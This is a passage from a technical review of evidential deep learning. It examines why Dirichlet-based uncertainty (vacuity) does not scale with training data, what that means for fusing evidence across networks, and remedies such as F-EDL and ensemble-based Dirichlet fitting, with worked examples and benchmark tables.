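Every familiar input has the same vacuity, including ambiguous photographs and rare kinds of image. This result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the loss's minimum. A real network may not reach it, and its vacuity will then vary between inputs, but nothing in the loss makes that variation match what the network has learned.

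Shen and colleagues show that this loss is equivalent to several others with different justifications, including the later version of prior networks and the loss of posterior networks. The equivalence to posterior networks is surprising because they multiply a density by the number of training examples, so their evidence appears to count training examples. But the loss still pulls total evidence towards 1/λ, and the network can reach that value by changing its densities. This agrees with the experiments on growing graphs, in which the uncertainty of networks of this kind stayed roughly constant.

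The 2018 loss fits the analysis less neatly. Shen and colleagues write its penalty as a divergence computed from all the evidence and find a fixed target that has no simple formula, but the original penalty leaves out the evidence for the correct class. With the original penalty, total evidence depends on how mixed the labels are, as in the example of copied slide labels. At full penalty weight and with two classes, vacuity is about 0.89 when the labels split almost evenly and about 0.31 when they split 90 to 10. Neither value depends on the number of examples, so the central objection still applies. Vacuity here measures the randomness of the labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

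Shen and colleagues also found errors in two of the 2022 proofs, which took the entropy of an infinitely narrow distribution to be zero when it is minus infinity. One theorem, about very small penalties, no longer holds after the correction. The other, which said that a large penalty prevents the distribution from shrinking to a point, holds for any positive penalty.

### More data, the same uncertainty

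To check the theory, Shen and colleagues trained networks on samples of increasing size and measured average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set, using the same entropy-based measure as the graph experiments. Test accuracy rose with more data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, both on real images and on artificial data with two features. Changing λ altered the networks' aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data.

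Davies and colleagues found a different sign that strength does not measure knowledge. They used three simple classifiers to predict the label of each test example from its Dirichlet strength alone. On IMDB film reviews, the best of the three was 94.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the network that took the reviews themselves as input. Almost all positive reviews had one strength and almost all negative reviews had another. On a 20-topic collection of newsgroup posts, strength alone gave 76% accuracy, compared with 80% for the network, and on MNIST digits it gave 38%, where guessing would give about 10%.

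Prior networks, which also train on unfamiliar examples, scored only 55% on the film reviews and 15% on the digits in the same test. The link between strength and class is therefore not inevitable in networks with Dirichlet outputs. Davies and colleagues attribute this link to the KL penalty's effect on overlapping classes.

### What this means for combining items

These papers study individual networks, so any conclusion about fusion is an inference from their results. If the penalty's weight sets the amount of evidence, adding the evidence from two networks weights each network by its training settings.

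Suppose there are three classes, and network A gives the evidence (6, 0, 0) for one item while network B gives (0, 5, 0) for another. By the formula of Shen and colleagues, total evidence is 5 when the setting λ is 0.2 and 10 when λ is 0.1, so halving λ could double B's evidence to (0, 10, 0) without adding any data.

| | Summed evidence | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B as trained | (6, 5, 0) | (0.50, 0.43, 0.07) | 0.21 |
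| B's evidence doubled | (6, 10, 0) | (0.37, 0.58, 0.05) | 0.16 |

The predicted class changes from the first to the second, and vacuity falls. B's own accuracy would not reveal the change, because B picks the second class either way. The prediction also reverses under averaging and the reduced Dempster rule. Weighting each opinion by 1 minus its vacuity makes the problem worse, because B's larger output also increases its weight.

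Using the same λ for both networks would not make their evidence reflect knowledge. At the optimum, each would give 1/λ units of evidence for every familiar input, so a network trained on a hundred examples would count as much as one trained on a million.

The problem is smaller when one network processes all the items, as when it reads ten documents in turn. When evidence is summed, multiplying all of it by the same factor changes the probabilities and the vacuity but not which class has the largest sum. Under Dempster's rule, the same rescaling can change which class wins. Suppose there are three classes, and one item gives 9 units to class 1 while two others give 4 units each to class 2. The rule gives class 2 about 13.3 units, so class 2 wins. If all the evidence is a tenth as large, class 1 wins with 0.90 units to about 0.85.

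The film reviews suggest that even a single network may not measure evidence on a common scale. If it gives nearly all positive reviews one strength of evidence and nearly all negative reviews another, then adding the evidence from one of each will nearly always favour the same side, whatever the reviews contain.

Training the networks together, or using held-out data to choose a multiplier for each one, may improve average accuracy, but neither makes the evidence measure a network's knowledge about a particular input.

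### Ranking doubtful cases

The main defence of evidential networks is that many uses do not need the evidence to have a meaningful scale. To send the most doubtful tenth of cases to a person, a hospital only has to rank the cases correctly, and doubling all the evidence does not change the ranking. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest that it explains the method's good results in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

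Shen and colleagues describe evidential networks as a kind of energy-based detector, which adds up the exponentials of a classifier's logits and treats a small sum as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. With an exponential activation, Dirichlet strength is almost the same sum. To test whether the Dirichlet theory contributed anything more, they replaced the loss with a simple squared error between the logarithms of the predicted and target Dirichlet parameters. The networks detected unfamiliar images about as well as before.

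They also varied λ between 0.0001 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and smaller values always improved detection. A user who tunes λ for detection will therefore choose a value at which the theory predicts a vacuity of about 0.001 for every familiar image. A vacuity threshold copied from a network trained with a different λ would be meaningless.

Evidential networks do not always rank inputs well. In the benchmark of November 2026, the evidential network ranked unfamiliar images less well than a plain softmax network. Shen and colleagues also found weaknesses in the variants designed to help with unfamiliar inputs. The performance of prior networks depended on whether the architecture included batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values. When they trained a posterior network to compress images to two numbers, unfamiliar images were mapped to the same region as familiar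 ones, so even an accurate density estimate could not separate them.

### Relaxed and flexible versions

Other researchers have changed the method itself, as in R-EDL, the relaxed version from 2024 with an adjustable prior weight W. Yoon and Kim (2025) compare it with their own method, F-EDL, in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. The table shows accuracy in per cent and how well each method tells familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (scaled to 100).

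| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, detection | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 82.8 | 51.4 | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Evidential network of 2018 | 83.6 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 56.2 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 61.8 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 75.4 |

R-EDL improves on the 2018 network in every column, but it does not restore a meaningful scale. It adds another setting, W, and vacuity becomes W divided by the sum of W and the total evidence. With 9 units of evidence, vacuity is 0.25 if W is 3 and 0.03 if W is 0.3. Some of the gains on CIFAR-100 probably come from better training, since the 2018 network's accuracy of 45.9% suggests that its training had partly stalled.

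F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more general one. Besides the parameters α, the network outputs a probability pₖ for each class and a positive number τ. The resulting distribution is a weighted mixture with one component per class:

p₁ × Dir(α with τ added to class 1) + … + p_K × Dir(α with τ added to class K).

It can therefore represent uncertainty between two clear alternatives. If α is (1, 1, 1), the class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and τ is 18, half the distribution lies near certainty about class 1 and half near certainty about class 2. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters (10, 10, 1) has the same mean and total strength, but it has a single peak around an even split between classes 1 and 2. F-EDL measures epistemic uncertainty as the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, which is 0.38 for the mixture and 0.02 for the ordinary Dirichlet.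 Yoon and Kim show a handwritten 9 that resembles a 7, for which F-EDL gave peaks near both digits and the 2018 network gave one overconfident peak.

Yoon and Kim also addressed the objection about data more directly by repeating Shen and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with 500 to 50,000 training images. F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while the 2018 network's showed no consistent trend.

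That is an improvement, but the test checks only the direction of the change. Predictions tend to become more one-sided as accuracy rises, and this also lowers a variance-based measure, even if the strength of the distribution stays the same. F-EDL's loss also still has no target for uncertainty. It averages the squared error over the mixture and adds a squared error for the probabilities pₖ. With a flexible enough network, both parts are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a point, whatever the size of the training set. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty. They propose using it for several views but say this would require a new fusion rule.

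F-EDL therefore improves detection and behaves better as data accumulate, but nobody has shown that its numbers are comparable between networks.

### Taking the scale from disagreement

The more promising remedies measure how much several predictions for the same input disagree, then choose a Dirichlet distribution with the same spread. Shen and colleagues point out that the 2023 impossibility result does not apply to these remedies, because their target is a computable distribution instead of a single label.

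*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* does this with ordinary softmax networks trained from different starting weights. If m is the mean probability they give a class and v is its variance, the matching strength is

S = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

The method averages this over the classes. If the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, S is 0.16/0.01 − 1 = 15. If the standard deviation is 0.05, S rises to 63. The strength now describes how closely the networks agree, which one can observe.

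The paper also gives an extreme example of what can happen without this anchor. An evidential network trained on CIFAR-100 with a poorly phased penalty reached a mean Dirichlet strength of about ten million and an accuracy of 1%. With a hundred classes, that strength gives a vacuity of about 0.00001, although the network had learned nothing. Pandey and Yu described the opposite problem, stalled training in which evidence disappears.

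On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the paper compared an ensemble of 50 networks with two single evidential networks. Each method could decline its most uncertain cases, using a threshold chosen on separate data to keep errors near 10%. The ensemble answered 701 of the 1,002 test cases with 89.9% accuracy, and the evidential networks answered 634 and 559 with about 91%. On the cases it answered, the ensemble's macro F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for the evidential networks. Some of this advantage must come just from using 50 networks, which raised accuracy on the full test set from about 76% to 80%.

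This approach restores part of the scale, because two ensembles built in the same way express strength in the same unit. But all the networks in an ensemble see the same training data, so their disagreement doesn't measure how the answer would change with different data. The parameters also cannot go straight into a fusion rule, because they can imply negative evidence. With a strength of 15, a class with a mean probability of 0.05 has a parameter of 0.75, which would mean evidence of −0.25.

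*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated passes through a dropout network, then divides K by S, as for vacuity. On MNIST, the median result was 0.33 for test digits, 0.53 for noisy ones and 19.19 for pictures of clothing. The medians are in the right order, but a true vacuity can't exceed 1. With ten classes, a value of 19.19 means that S is about 0.5, far below the 10 that an evidential network has with no evidence.

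Hoblos and colleagues had more mixed results on Titanic passenger records. For records from an unrelated dataset on forest fires, the dropout method's median rose from 0.026 to 2.0, while the 2018 method's vacuity fell from 0.57 to 0.003, a serious failure. For noisy passenger records, the dropout method's median barely rose, to 0.028. The scale also depends on how many units the user switches off, and they used different rates for the two datasets. Their method can improve detection, but the evidence it produces can't be added across networks.

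Shen and colleagues' remedy comes closest to the reference distribution. They train 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The Dirichlet network's uncertainty fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew. It needs only one pass per input, but the user must first train the 100 networks.

Its effect on detection was small on CIFAR-10, so a better scale evidently does not ensure much better detection. Averaged over four kinds of unfamiliar image, the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one was 94.9%, compared with 92.9% for the 2018 method and 94.3% for the best of the other methods trained directly on labels. On CIFAR-100, an older method that copies an ensemble of networks with different starting weights scored 75.7%, compared with 66.9% for the 2018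 method.

Even this scale needs a correction, because overlapping subsets resemble one another more than fresh training sets do. For a simple average of labels, estimates from random 80% subsets have only a quarter of the variance of estimates from fresh full-size samples, so the fitted strength would be about four times too large. That factor does not depend on the size of the training set, so a user could correct for it, at least in this simple case.

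Even if the evidence had the correct scale, adding it would not be justified. Suppose one network has learned from 10,000 examples that a certain kind of blurred photograph shows a wolf 60% of the time, so it assigns 6,000 units of evidence to "wolf" and 4,000 to "dog". Another has learned from 20 examples that a certain kind of paw print always belongs to a dog, so it assigns 20 units to "dog". Both amounts match what the networks have learned. Adding them gives "wolf" a probability of 0.60, because the units from the photograph far outnumber those from the paw print. If the two items are independent given the class and both animals are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "dog" a probability of about 0.93. The 10,000 examples make the 60% estimate precise, but the photograph is still only weak evidence for "wolf", and addition wrongly lets it outweigh the paw print.
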